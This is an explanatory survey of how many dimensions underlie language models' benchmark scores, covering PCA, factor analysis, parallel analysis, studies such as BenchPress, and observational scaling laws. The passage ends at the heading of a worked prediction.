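# Low-dimensional structure of model capabilities and observational scaling analyses

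## What does it mean for benchmark scores to have few dimensions?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a rule for scoring the answers, used to compare AI models. Developers and outside evaluators run language models on dozens of benchmarks, covering subjects such as school mathematics, graduate science, programming and common-sense puzzles. A model that does well on one benchmark tends to do well on the others, so a few numbers per model, sometimes just one, can summarize most of the information in its scores. Statisticians call such data low-dimensional. Psychologists found the same pattern in human test scores more than a century ago and developed many of the methods for studying it.

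The pattern has practical uses. With an observational scaling law, researchers predict how models will do on a new task from a short summary of their existing benchmark scores, rather than from the computing power used in training, as in an ordinary scaling law. They can also use the summary to check whether a new test, such as one for honesty, distinguishes models in ways that general capability does not. Both uses depend on the number of dimensions, which is partly a result of arithmetic that is not specific to AI.

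### From a table of scores to a component

The starting point is a score matrix, a table with one row per model and one column per benchmark. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, built one from 39 models and 14 benchmarks. Only 42% of its cells had scores, because later models were not tested on the older benchmarks and the newer benchmarks did not exist when the early models came out. Much of his analysis used only the 19 models with complete results on five core benchmarks.

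A model's scores can be plotted as a point in a space with one axis per benchmark. When the benchmarks overlap, the models form a long, thin cloud, rather than the round one they would form if the benchmarks had nothing in common. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the cloud's long axis. In *Principal component analysis*, Jolliffe and Cadima (2016) trace the method to Pearson and Hotelling and explain its steps.

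The analyst first centers the table by subtracting from every score the mean of its column. A benchmark on which the average model gets 90% and one on which it gets 20% now look alike, since only the differences between models remain. Then comes rescaling: divide each column by its standard deviation, so that a score of +2 means two standard deviations above the average model on any benchmark. PCA looks for variance, variance depends on the units, and without this step the columns with the widest spread would dominate the result. (Rescaling is a choice, and it can change the number of dimensions one finds.)

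The standardized table Z has a row for each of n models and a column for each of k benchmarks. The correlation matrix R = ZᵀZ/(n − 1) is a k-by-k table of the correlations between every pair of benchmarks, with ones down its diagonal.

The first principal component is the weighted sum of benchmarks on which the models differ most. If the weights form a vector a, the variance of the weighted sum is aᵀRa. Bigger weights would increase this variance without limit, so the squares of the weights have to add up to 1. Maximizing the variance under this restriction leads to the equation Ra = λa. A vector that satisfies it is an eigenvector of R, which means that multiplying it by R only rescales it by a number λ, its eigenvalue. This eigenvalue is also the variance of the weighted sum, so the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue gives the first principal component. The one with the next largest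 gives the second, which is uncorrelated with the first, and so on until k components account for all the variance.

Each standardized benchmark has a variance of 1, so the total variance is k. A component's share of that total, λ/k, is called the variance explained. The weights in the eigenvector are called loadings. A model's weighted sum of standardized scores is its score on the component, and when the columns are capability benchmarks, researchers call its score on the first component a capability score. The overall sign of a component is arbitrary, so software may reverse it. Some programs also multiply the loadings by √λ, which turns each one into the correlation between a benchmark and the component.

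A component's share of the variance is a poor guide to its importance. Jolliffe and Cadima analyze 88 fossil teeth from an early mammal, with nine measurements per tooth. The first component accounts for 78.8% of the variance and represents overall size, with all its loadings having the same sign. The second accounts for 16.7% and contrasts length with height and width, so it measures an aspect of shape. Yet the teeth fall into two groups along this second component, one probably a single species and the other an unidentified relative.

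### What a 70% first component amounts to

Suppose that k standardized benchmarks all correlate with one another at the same positive value r. By symmetry, the first component weights them equally. Multiply R by a vector of equal weights and each entry grows by a factor of 1 + (k − 1)r: 1 for the benchmark's correlation with itself, and r for each of the others. That is the first eigenvalue. The other k − 1 eigenvalues all equal 1 − r. So the first component explains

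(1 + (k − 1)r) / k = r + (1 − r)/k

of the variance.

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) tested 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks and found a mean correlation of 0.675 between benchmarks. With k = 12 and r = 0.675, the formula 1 + (k − 1)r gives a first eigenvalue of 8.425, or 70.2% of the variance. PCA on the actual scores gave 70.8%. The formula gives a lower bound because real correlations vary around their mean and PCA can give more weight to the benchmarks that overlap most. Since the mean correlation predicts the first component's share to within a percentage point, the two results are very nearly the same finding.

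The formula also has k in it, which is awkward for comparisons between studies.

| Benchmarks (k) | Correlation (r) | First component's share | Effective dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 62.5% | 2.3 |
| 12 | 0.5 | 54% | 3.2 |
| 40 | 0.5 | 51% | 3.7 |
| 4 | 0.675 | 76% | 1.7 |
| 12 | 0.675 | 70% | 2.0 |
| 40 | 0.675 | 68% | 2.1 |

When benchmarks correlate with each other at 0.5, the first component explains 62.5% of the variance in 4 benchmarks and 51% in 40. As the number of benchmarks grows, this share falls toward the correlation itself, so a study with five benchmarks will report a more dominant first component than a study with thirty, even if the models and the typical correlation are identical.

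A component that explains 70% of the variance predicts any one benchmark only roughly. In the 12-benchmark example, each benchmark correlates with the component at √0.702, or 0.84, so the prediction errors have a standard deviation about 0.55 times that of the original scores. If accuracies on some benchmark have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, a prediction from the first component alone will typically miss by about 8 points. That is accurate enough to sort strong models from weak ones, but not to choose between two models of similar strength for a particular job.

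### Counting the dimensions

The last column of the table gives effective dimensionality, which uses all the eigenvalues, whereas the variance share uses only one. Its formula is the participation ratio, (Σλ)² / Σλ², where λ are the eigenvalues. The result is 1 if one component holds all the variance and m if m components share it equally. Del Giudice (2020), in *Effective Dimensionality*, describes it as the number of uncorrelated, equally large dimensions that would be equivalent to the observed ones. If all k benchmarks have the same pairwise correlation r, the formula simplifies to k / (1 + (k − 1)r²), which is 2.0 for the 12 benchmarks.

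This example has only one sizeable dimension, so its effective dimensionality of 2.0 should not be read as "two abilities". One eigenvalue is 8.425 and the other eleven are 0.325 each; together, those eleven add the extra 1. Del Giudice likewise warns that the measure does not distinguish signal from noise, so noisier tests look higher-dimensional. Sha and Zhao (2026), who brought the measure to AI benchmarks in *BenchScope*, treat it as an upper bound that holds for one benchmark and one population of models. In their widest case, for example, they treated each of the 1,140 practical programming tasks in BigCodeBench as its own test and got an effective dimensionality of 29 across 153 models, but only eight or nine components were larger than chance would produce.

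Small samples cause an error in the other direction. When eigenvalues are computed from only a few models, the large ones are too large and the small ones too small, which lowers the participation ratio. *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) found this bias to be severe. For pure noise, Sha and Zhao approximate the estimated participation ratio as TN/(T + N), where T is the number of tests and N is the number of models. Twelve unrelated benchmarks have a true dimensionality of 12, but with 26 models the estimate would be about 8.

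Choosing a whole number of dimensions requires a rule for how many components to keep. The Kaiser criterion, an old rule, keeps every component with an eigenvalue above 1, on the reasoning that a component should explain at least as much variance as a single benchmark. But a component can pass this threshold by chance. In a table of random numbers with 26 rows and 12 columns, the largest eigenvalue is typically about 2.5, even though every true correlation is zero.

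Parallel analysis, which Horn proposed in 1965, uses this fact as its baseline. *Exploratory Graph Analysis for Factor Retention* describes the usual procedure. The analyst generates about 100 tables of random numbers with the same number of rows and columns as the real one, computes the eigenvalues of each, and ranks them from largest to smallest. Starting with the largest, the analyst compares each real eigenvalue with the average of the random eigenvalues of the same rank, or with their 95th percentile for a stricter test, and keeps components until a real eigenvalue fails to exceed that threshold. Krakauer used a common variant, shuffling the real scores instead of drawing new random numbers. *Risky Business*, a paper on survey data, reports that studies comparing such rules consistently favored parallel analysis over the Kaiser criterion and over judging by eye where a plot of the eigenvalues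 bends.

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applied parallel analysis to 156 language models and 10 benchmarks, and the result supported one factor, which explained 75% of the variance. But Del Giudice points out that parallel analysis may find too few factors when the real ones correlate strongly with one another. Abilities that all rise together as models get bigger would probably correlate this way, so there may be more than one factor.

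### Components and factors

That last study uses factor analysis, which is a different method from PCA. PCA re-describes the scores without assuming anything about how they arose. Factor analysis assumes they arose from x = Lf + e, where x is a model's benchmark scores, f its position on a few hidden factors, L the loadings, and e whatever is specific to each benchmark, including measurement noise. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, shows that PCA amounts to the same equation with e set to zero. If a benchmark's odd answer format lowers some models' scores, factor analysis can assign that effect to e, while PCA mixes it into the components. When every pair of k benchmarks has the same correlation r, a common factor accounts for a share r of the variance and the first component for r + (1 − r)/k. The extra (1 − r)/k is benchmark-specific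 variance, which is under 3 percentage points for 12 benchmarks correlated at 0.675 but 12.5 points for 4 benchmarks correlated at 0.5.

### Spearman's schoolboys

Factor analysis grew out of the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 paper on "general intelligence". Spearman ranked boys at a preparatory school in classics, French, English, mathematics, musical talent and pitch discrimination (the ability to tell two musical pitches apart). All fifteen correlations were positive, from 0.40 between pitch discrimination and music to 0.83 between classics and French. Psychologists call this pattern, in which every test correlates positively with every other, a positive manifold. The average correlation is 0.61, so by the formula above a first component would explain at least 68% of the variance, not far from the figure for the chat models. (Larger human test batteries usually give 40% to 60%,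 according to Krakauer.) Language models show a positive manifold too. Krakauer compared eight benchmarks and found that all 28 correlations were positive, from 0.42 to 0.96.

Spearman also saw that noise in tests hides part of their overlap, and he checked his correction for it with a shooting experiment. A man and a woman each fired repeatedly at the same sequence of numbered bands on a target. Their hits correlated at only 0.52, but the man's rounds correlated with one another at just 0.74, and the woman's at 0.36. Dividing 0.52 by √(0.74 × 0.36) gives almost exactly 1, as expected for two people aiming at the same things. Scores on a benchmark with few questions are also noisy, so their low correlation with other benchmarks may be weak evidence about what the benchmark measures.

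Spearman concluded from his tables that dissimilar mental activities correlate because they all draw on some common function "(or group of Functions)". He thus allowed for more than one function, and he declined to speculate in that paper about what it was. Psychologists have argued about it ever since. Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, the first component of a set of tests, which describes their correlations, from psychological g, a single mental capacity that causes those correlations.

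A dominant first component can appear without a single general ability behind it. In Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916, the mind has many small independent elements, and each test draws on a random selection of them. Two tests correlate because their selections overlap. If every test uses two thirds of the elements, any two tests will correlate at about two thirds, and a PCA will return a first component with roughly 70% of the variance, as in the worked example. This happens even though none of the elements is a general ability. A single ability behind all the tests would produce the same correlation matrix, so PCA cannot distinguish the two accounts. The distinction hardly matters for prediction, but it matters a good deal for claims that training has improved a model's single general ability.

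### Capability, and the case for a separate reliability dimension

Kearns argues that researchers can only infer a capability from scores, such as the ability to do mathematics. This is because a model's score on any single benchmark also depends on the benchmark's wording, its errors and whether its questions leaked into the training data. General capability is the broadest capability inferred this way, and the capability score is an estimate of it.

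Reliability is a different property. It describes how consistent, robust, predictable and safe a system's behavior is, apart from its average accuracy. (Psychologists also call a test reliable when it contains little noise, but that is a property of the test.) Two AI agents could each complete 80% of their tasks but differ in reliability. The first always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while the second has an 80% chance of succeeding on any task. If each task is run five times, the first agent succeeds every time on 80% of the tasks, and the second on about 33%. A company could build a process around the first agent by not giving it the tasks it fails, but would find it much harder to build one around the second.

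A safety dimension separate from capability is useful partly because the two are easy to confuse. Ren and colleagues point out that more capable systems cause fewer random accidents but could also do more harm if misused. If a safety benchmark mostly tracks the capability score, a bigger training run will raise the safety score too, and a developer can present ordinary progress as safety research, a practice Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. A measure that varies independently of capability would show which problems are likely to shrink as models improve and which need separate work. It would also help a buyer choose between two equally capable models.

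A PCA of capability benchmarks cannot settle whether such a dimension exists, because it can only find directions that its columns contain. Adding one reliability benchmark helps little. If the 12 benchmarks in the worked example were joined by a thirteenth that measured reliability perfectly and was uncorrelated with the rest, it would form its own component with an eigenvalue of exactly 1, or 7.7% of the variance. Random tables of that size have a second eigenvalue of around 2, so parallel analysis would reject the component even though the dimension is real. Four reliability benchmarks that correlated with one another at 0.675, and with nothing else, would produce an eigenvalue of about 3 and should pass the test.

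Spearman found a small example of this in his data on schoolboys. A single common function seemed to account for everything their test scores shared until he compared two Latin tests with two French ones. The Latin tests correlated with each other at 0.66 and the French tests at 0.71, but Latin correlated with French at only 0.59. After he corrected for noise, the factor shared by the Latin tests correlated at 0.86 with the factor shared by the French tests. About a quarter of each pair's shared variance was therefore specific to the language, which he could not have detected with only one test of each.

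## How many dimensions have studies of language models found?

Most researchers who have counted dimensions in language models' benchmark scores report between one and three. In tables of agent benchmarks, though, it can take eight components to cover 80% of the variance. These counts are hard to compare because the researchers used different data and different rules for deciding how many dimensions to count. Some analyzed hundreds of open models' scores on what was largely a single exam, while others analyzed a few dozen leading models using whatever scores the developers chose to publish.

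### Three factors, then one

In an early study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analyzed 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a broad suite of language-model tests. They found three factors, which they interpreted as reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. The exact number of factors is uncertain because 29 models is a small sample for 27 tasks. With so few models, two unrelated tasks can easily show a correlation of 0.3 or −0.3 by chance.

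In *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models*, Ilić (2023) found a single factor in a much larger sample of 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of downloadable models. He started with 60 subtests, 57 of them subjects from a multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and dropped those on which more than a fifth of the models scored below 26%, about what guessing yields. One factor accounted for 85.4% of the variance in the remaining 22. When he repeated the analysis with 88 models on the ten tests of GLUE, an older set of language-understanding tasks, one factor accounted for 85% of the variance.

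The average correlation between tests was 0.84 in both tables. A common factor's share of the variance is close to the average correlation, so the 85% adds little to the 0.84. Nearly all of the leaderboard subtests were subjects from one exam with the same question format, which leaves little variation for a second dimension to explain.

Three of Ilić's rules for counting factors pointed to one factor in the leaderboard data, but parallel analysis pointed to two. He kept one because the two factors correlated at 0.8, the second raised the variance explained only to 87%, and the tests that loaded on it had no obvious theme. Only one test, TruthfulQA, loaded mainly on the second factor. It checks whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. TruthfulQA also had the lowest loading on the general factor, 0.57, so the general factor explained only about a third of the variance in its scores.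 It was the only test of truthfulness in the table, and one test is too few to establish a separate factor.

Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analyzed 591 leaderboard models on 12 tests. They had chosen the tests to represent fluid reasoning, domain knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge, four abilities from a theory of human intelligence. The four-ability model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then supported one factor, but a one-factor model fitted the correlations poorly, and a two-factor model did little better. They settled on a model with a general factor behind all 12 tests and a weaker factor behind the knowledge and reading tests. It also allows three pairs of similar tests to correlate beyond what the factors explain. The general factor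 explained 65.6% of the variance.

Their labels for the tests predicted the correlations poorly. The lowest of the 66 correlations, 0.35, was between two sets of questions that both came from MMLU's elementary mathematics section. Both sets were short, which makes scores noisier, but correcting for measurement noise with Spearman's method only raises the correlation to about 0.44.

Some later papers confuse the two results. For example, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) attributes the 85% to the study of 591 models, but it comes from Ilić's earlier paper. The gap between 85% and 66% is partly due to method. The 12 tests had an average correlation of 0.73, so the first component of a PCA would have explained at least 75% of their variance. The 66% is lower because Ilić and Gignac's model assigns some of the shared variance to the narrower factor and the overlapping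 pairs.

### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos built the widest table of leading models so far, along with a tool called BenchPress that predicts its missing scores. They started from the release documents of a few prominent models, looked up every other model those documents mentioned, and filled gaps from public leaderboards. This gave 188 models and 316 benchmarks, with 7.6% of the cells filled. They merged near-duplicates, then kept models with at least 15 scores and benchmarks with at least eight. The final table has 2,604 scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which fill 23.3% of the cells. The newest model is from April 2026.

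Ordinary PCA needs a complete table, so the researchers instead hid some of the known scores and tested which rank predicted them best. In a table of rank r, every score is the sum of r products, each of a number for the model and a number for the benchmark. They filled in the table with an algorithm called Soft-Impute, which guesses the missing cells, finds the closest table of the chosen rank, uses that table to improve the guesses, and repeats until they settle. The median percentage error on the hidden scores was lowest at rank 2.

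To test whether the algorithm was simply copying a model's scores from a related model released around the same time, the researchers removed the newest 17 models from the table. They then predicted a third of each model's scores from its other scores and those of older models. Rank 2 still did best when the scores were transformed to stretch differences near 0% and 100%. On raw scores, ranks 1, 2 and 3 did about equally well.

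The best rank for prediction also depends on how much data there is. A rank-2 table of this size has 430 free parameters and a rank-3 table has 642, and the average benchmark has fewer than 20 scores from which to estimate its share. Including a real third dimension can make predictions worse when the errors in estimating it outweigh the information it adds. A dimension that matters on only a few benchmarks also barely changes the median error. Rank 2 may therefore be the most structure that can be estimated from 2,604 scores, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that a third factor could emerge as the table grows.

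Their second piece of evidence comes from running PCA on parts of the table with no gaps. The third column below gives the maximum possible number of components for n models and k benchmarks. This is the smaller of k and n − 1, because n models can differ in at most n − 1 directions after centering.

| Models | Benchmarks | Most components possible | First component | First two together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
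| 42 | 4 | 4 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 11 | 7 | 7 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 7 | 10 | 6 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 6 | 13 | 5 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that two components explain over 90% of the variance in every row. But a table of six models can have at most five components, however many benchmarks it includes. If the scores of six models on 13 benchmarks were pure noise, the first two components would still explain about two thirds of the variance. The top row has many models but only four benchmarks, which inflates the first component's share. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also centered each benchmark's scores without rescaling them, so the benchmarks with the widest spread count the most. The table with 11 models and seven benchmarks is the best balanced of the four. Its first component explains the smallest share of the variance, and its second explains 13%, which is hard to dismiss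 but also hard to estimate precisely with only 11 models.

### What the two factors measure

To interpret the factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the whole table at rank 2 and analyzed the result. The first factor is general capability, with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at the top and models with around a billion parameters near the bottom. All 133 benchmarks load on it with the same sign and at broadly similar strength. Some of that evenness comes from the method, because the two-factor model supplied more than three quarters of the cells. The scores that developers and evaluators reported are better evidence, and in those scores 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with the first factor.

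The second factor has coding and long-document benchmarks at one end and competition mathematics and web-search agents at the other. It does not rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, scores higher on it than GPT-5.5. Ruan and colleagues (2024), whose observational scaling laws use three components, also found later components that emphasize mathematics and programming.

The age of the benchmarks may partly explain this contrast. Two of the five benchmarks furthest toward the mathematics end are contests from 2026, while the coding end includes older tests such as MBPP+ and BigCodeBench. Few models have scores on both the oldest and the newest tests, so relative strength in mathematics is hard to distinguish from a difference between generations of models and tests.

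### How well BenchPress predicts, and where it fails

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of score transformations and prediction methods. The one they adopted converts each percentage score s to log(s/(100 − s)) and standardizes the columns. It then predicts the score of model m on benchmark b as

overall mean + offset for m + offset for b + u₁v₁ + u₂v₂

and converts the answer back to a percentage. The two u's belong to the model and the two v's to the benchmark. Counting its offset, each model gets three numbers, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the scores as largely determined by two.

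When half of each model's known scores were hidden, BenchPress predicted the hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. Guessing the benchmark's average for every model gave a median error of 11.0 points, and a simple adjustment for each model's overall strength reduced that to 8.2. BenchPress also ranked two models correctly 92% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark were at least five points apart.

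Some of the other accuracy figures overstate the method's accuracy. In one test, BenchPress learned only from models older than the one it was predicting, as it would have to for a new release. Across 27 such models, the median error fell from 9.2 points with one known score to 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten. These medians include the known scores, which count as having zero error. For a model with 30 scores, ten of them known, the reported median is therefore the 25th percentile of the errors on the other 20. The same problem affects another result, that five well-chosen benchmarks recover a model's full set of scores with a median error of 3.9 points. The researchers also chose those five benchmarks using the same table on which they measured the error.

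Prediction errors varied about fortyfold across models. They were larger for weak models, for models not trained to reason step by step, and for models with no close match in the table. Benchmarks were harder to predict when they had few known scores or a wide spread of scores. Removing the benchmarks most closely related to the one being predicted also made prediction harder, but removing other benchmarks on the same topic made no clear difference.

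Of the 132 benchmarks with enough data to check, 127 had a correlation of at least 0.85, positive or negative, with some other benchmark. Many of these correlations could be due to chance, because Zeng and Papailiopoulos included pairs of benchmarks with as few as five models in common. With five models, about one in 15 pairs of unrelated benchmarks would reach 0.85 by chance, and each benchmark was compared with many others. They give the example of a test of professional work and a test of web search, which correlate at 0.99 across five frontier models.

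A safety suite's best match was 0.62, the lowest of any benchmark. Like TruthfulQA in Ilić's data, the suite was an outlier among capability tests, which could reflect a separate dimension or just measurement noise.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos updated the table in August 2026 to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, and the median error was similar, at 4.4 points. They kept the rank at 2, so the update confirms that the tool still works but does not re-estimate the number of dimensions.

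### Agents look less one-dimensional

The single general factor is weaker in data on AI agents, which are models with software that lets them take actions such as running code or browsing the web. In *Messier*, Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues (2026) collected 923,158 records from 30 agent benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into five groups: programming, research and reasoning, office work, web and desktop navigation, and function calling (choosing and using the right software tool). They estimated each model's ability in each group and ran a PCA on the 55 models with results in at least two groups. The first component explained 54.8% of the variance, which implies an average correlation between groups of no more than about 0.44. It took three components to reach 80%, and would have taken four if the groups were unrelated.

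They also compared individual benchmarks, replacing each model's score with its rank. The four tables they used ranged from 169 models on 28 benchmarks to 162 models on nine. The first component explained between 25.0% and 33.5% of the variance. It took eight components to explain 80% in the largest table and four in the smallest.

These shares are probably too low, because Krsteski and colleagues filled every empty cell with its column's average. A model with a filled-in score on either of two benchmarks adds nothing to the correlation between them. If half the cells in each column were missing at random, this would halve every correlation. Nine benchmarks with true correlations of 0.7 would appear to correlate at 0.35, and the first component's share would fall from 73% to 42%. So the ranked tables are weak evidence that agents have many separate abilities.

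The same corpus also supports a useful single scale of ability. Krsteski and colleagues fitted a statistical model in which a language model's chance of success on a task depends only on the difference between its ability and the task's difficulty. The resulting ranking of 74 language models correlated at 0.84 with their ranking in a general capability index from the research organization Epoch AI.

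### A 95% component from ten models

The largest first component reported in this literature explains 95.25% of the variance, but it comes from a very small sample. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, ran ten models on 23 cybersecurity tasks from eight benchmarks. They conclude that most of the tasks separate strong models from weak ones along a single axis.

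If the tasks were the columns of Berriche and colleagues' PCA, they would have to correlate with one another at about 0.95 on average. That is hard to reconcile with the weak agreement they found between similar benchmarks. Two benchmarks that test how well models rate the severity of software vulnerabilities produce rankings with a correlation (Kendall's tau) of only 0.29. For two tests of identifying the attacker behind an incident, it is 0.24. A possible explanation is that the columns were the models, since the paper describes a 23 by 10 table with standardized columns. In that case, the 95% would mostly reflect differences in difficulty between tasks, which are similar across models.

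The audit by Berriche and colleagues also shows that a low correlation between benchmarks need not mean that they test different abilities. They attribute most of the disagreement between the matching tasks to scoring rules, such as whether an answer can earn partial credit. Technical faults, which can look like extra dimensions or hide real ones, had even larger effects. One benchmark's software stopped each answer at the first line break, which cut off Qwen3.6 before it had answered anything. Fixing this and leaving enough room for its reasoning raised its score by 85.9 points. After they standardized the procedures, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

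### The counts together

| Study | Models | Benchmarks | Method | First component or factor | Number retained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 tasks | Factor analysis | – | 3 |
| Ilić, leaderboard | 1,232 | 22 subtests | Factor analysis | 85.4% | 1 |
| Ilić, GLUE | 88 | 10 | Factor analysis | 85% | 1 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | General factor plus narrower factor | 65.6% | 2 |
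| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, full table | 84 | 133 | Prediction of hidden scores | – | 2 |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos, complete parts | 6 to 42 | 4 to 13 | PCA, columns not rescaled | 78.2% to 90.4% | 2 |
| Krsteski and colleagues, groups | 55 | 5 groups | PCA | 54.8% | 3 to reach 80% |
| Krsteski and colleagues, ranks | 162 to 169 | 9 to 28 | PCA of ranks | 25.0% to 33.5% | 4 to 8 to reach 80% |
| Berriche and colleagues | 10 | 23 tasks | PCA | 95.25% | 1 |

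Most of these studies find a strong general factor, but the last column mixes several kinds of count. The same data can give different numbers for the components that explain more variance than they would in random data, the factors the analyst can interpret, the rank that predicts best, and the components needed to explain 80% of the variance.

### Why good predictions do not mean two abilities

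BenchPress predicts most benchmark scores to within a few points using two factors, but this does not show that language models have only two abilities. Its median error is about 42% of the error from guessing each benchmark's average. If the two sets of errors have similarly shaped distributions, about 18% of the variance remains unexplained (0.42² ≈ 0.18). Across 133 benchmarks, that is as much variance as about 23 entire benchmarks contain. Part of it is noise, since changing the testing software alone can move a score by more than five points. The rest could include many narrow abilities, each too small or too rarely tested to improve the typical prediction.

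Abilities that grow together also look like one dimension. Among schoolchildren, shoe size predicts vocabulary quite well, because both increase with age. If developers improve mathematics and programming in every new model, a single number will predict both, even if the two depend on different training data and a model trained on only one of them could be good at that one and poor at the other.

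An analysis can also find too many dimensions. Suppose models differ in only one ability, but some benchmarks are easy and others hard. The easy ones separate weak models but give all strong models nearly full marks, while the hard ones separate strong models but give all weak models similarly low scores. No single linear factor fits both kinds, so the analysis may return a second factor that reflects only difficulty. BenchPress's transformation of the scores reduces this problem but may not remove it.

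The two factors also have no unique meaning, because an analyst can rotate the two axes to any angle and adjust the loadings to match without changing any prediction. For example, the analyst could equally well replace "general capability" and "coding versus mathematics" with one axis mostly for coding and another mostly for mathematics. The scores determine the plane in which the models lie, but the analyst chooses the axes within it.

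Methods that do not assume two factors are about as accurate. In Zeng and Papailiopoulos's comparison, simple regressions on the most similar benchmarks had a median error of about 4.6 points, though they could fill in only about 84% of the hidden cells. GPT-5.5's error was 4.7 points when it was given the scores of five similar models with all names hidden. With the names visible, its error fell to 3.5, perhaps because it had memorized published results.

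In *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*, Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network with no fixed rank on over a million artificial tables, some with a few dominant factors and others with long tails of weaker ones. Without further training, it filled in a February 2026 version of the BenchPress table more accurately than a standard regression method did. All of these methods rely on overlap between benchmarks, so their success shows that the overlap is large among the models and tests in the table. A model with an unusual mix of abilities would be harder to predict, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that BenchPress cannot do so reliably when no other model has a similar profile.

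## How do observational scaling laws predict performance across model families?

The overlap between benchmarks that allows BenchPress to fill in missing scores can also take the place of training compute, the computing power used to train a model, in a scaling law. Researchers count compute in floating-point operations (FLOPs), the individual additions and multiplications a computer performs. For most language models they estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. On logarithmic scales an ordinary scaling law is a straight line:

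log(E_m) ≈ β_f log(C_m) + α_f

E_m is the error of model m and C_m is its training compute. The slope β_f and intercept α_f apply to only one model family f, such as the three sizes of Llama-2. Benchmark accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so researchers fit it with an S-shaped logistic curve, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), instead of a line. According to Kearns, Owen found in 2024 that this curve related scale to benchmark scores most accurately.

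A single curve relating compute to performance would fit badly across model families, because developers get very different results from the same compute. In the data collected for *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), the largest BLOOM model used more than four times the compute of Llama-2 7B but scored 31% on MMLU, against Llama-2 7B's 44%. Phi-2 scored 58% with about a quarter of Llama-2 7B's compute.

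Fitting each family separately avoids this problem, but most families have only three to five models. When Ruan and colleagues tried it with two families, each family's curve extrapolated well on one task and badly on another. Separate fits are also impossible for proprietary models such as GPT-4, whose developers do not publish their training compute.

### Three equations

Ruan and colleagues propose that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capabilities, and that the same few capabilities determine benchmark scores in every family. The first of their three equations describes scores on standard benchmarks:

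B_i,m ≈ γ_iᵀ S_m

B_i,m is the score of model m on benchmark i. S_m is the model's capability vector, a short list of numbers (three in most of their work). γ_i is the vector of the benchmark's loadings on those capabilities, and γ_iᵀS_m is the sum of the capabilities, each multiplied by its loading.

The second equation relates capabilities to compute:

S_m ≈ θ_f log(C_m) + ν_f

For each capability, θ_f gives the rate at which it grows with log compute in family f, and ν_f gives the family's starting level. The third equation predicts accuracy Y_m on some new task, which researchers call the downstream task:

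σ⁻¹(Y_m) ≈ βᵀ S_m + α

The function σ⁻¹(Y) = log(Y/(1 − Y)) converts an accuracy into log-odds, β says how much each capability matters for the task, and α sets the task's overall difficulty. (Ruan and colleagues write the equations for error rates but fit them to accuracies, which only reverses some signs.)

Only the second equation depends on the family. Substituting it into the third gives

σ⁻¹(Y_m) ≈ (βᵀθ_f) log(C_m) + (βᵀν_f + α),

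which is an ordinary compute law for one family. But β and α are the same for every family, so an analyst can estimate them from all the available models at once. The prediction itself needs no compute figure, since it goes from a model's benchmark scores to its capability vector and from there to the new task.

### Fitting the law

The analyst starts with a score matrix and fills any gaps (less than 1% of the cells in this case) by repeatedly estimating them from the first principal component, much as Soft-Impute does. The analyst then centers the columns, runs a PCA and keeps the first three components. A model's scores on those components form its capability vector.

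A least-squares regression then fits β and α to the known accuracies on the new task. A further parameter allows for accuracy of up to 20% from guessing, and its fitted value was zero in most experiments.

The last step expresses each model's predicted ability in Llama-2 compute, which makes the results easier to read. For the Llama-2 models, the analyst fits predicted log-odds as a linear function of log compute, with slope w and intercept b. For any other model m, (βᵀS_m + α − b)/w is then the log of the compute a Llama-2 model would need for the same predicted accuracy.

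### The data

Ruan and colleagues used 77 base models (models without instruction tuning) from 21 families. Their eight benchmarks were MMLU, TruthfulQA, three commonsense tests (ARC-C, HellaSwag and Winogrande), GSM8K for math word problems, HumanEval for programming and XWinograd for multilingual ability. The first principal component explained nearly 80% of the variance, and the first three explained about 97%. In a separate set of instruction-tuned models that included GPT-4 and Claude 2, the first three explained 98.6%. Like Zeng and Papailiopoulos, Ruan and colleagues centered the columns without rescaling them.

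Within each family with a consistent training recipe, the first component rose linearly with log compute, with an R² above 0.9. An R² that high is weak evidence for a family of three models, because three unrelated points produce one about one time in five. Families such as OPT and Pythia, with eight models each, are a harder test. The second and third components also tended to follow log compute, but less closely.

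The first component also distinguishes models over a wider range of capability than any single benchmark. Weak models score at chance on MMLU and GSM8K, while strong models all do well on HellaSwag and Winogrande. The first component separates models across at least five orders of magnitude of compute.

### A worked prediction

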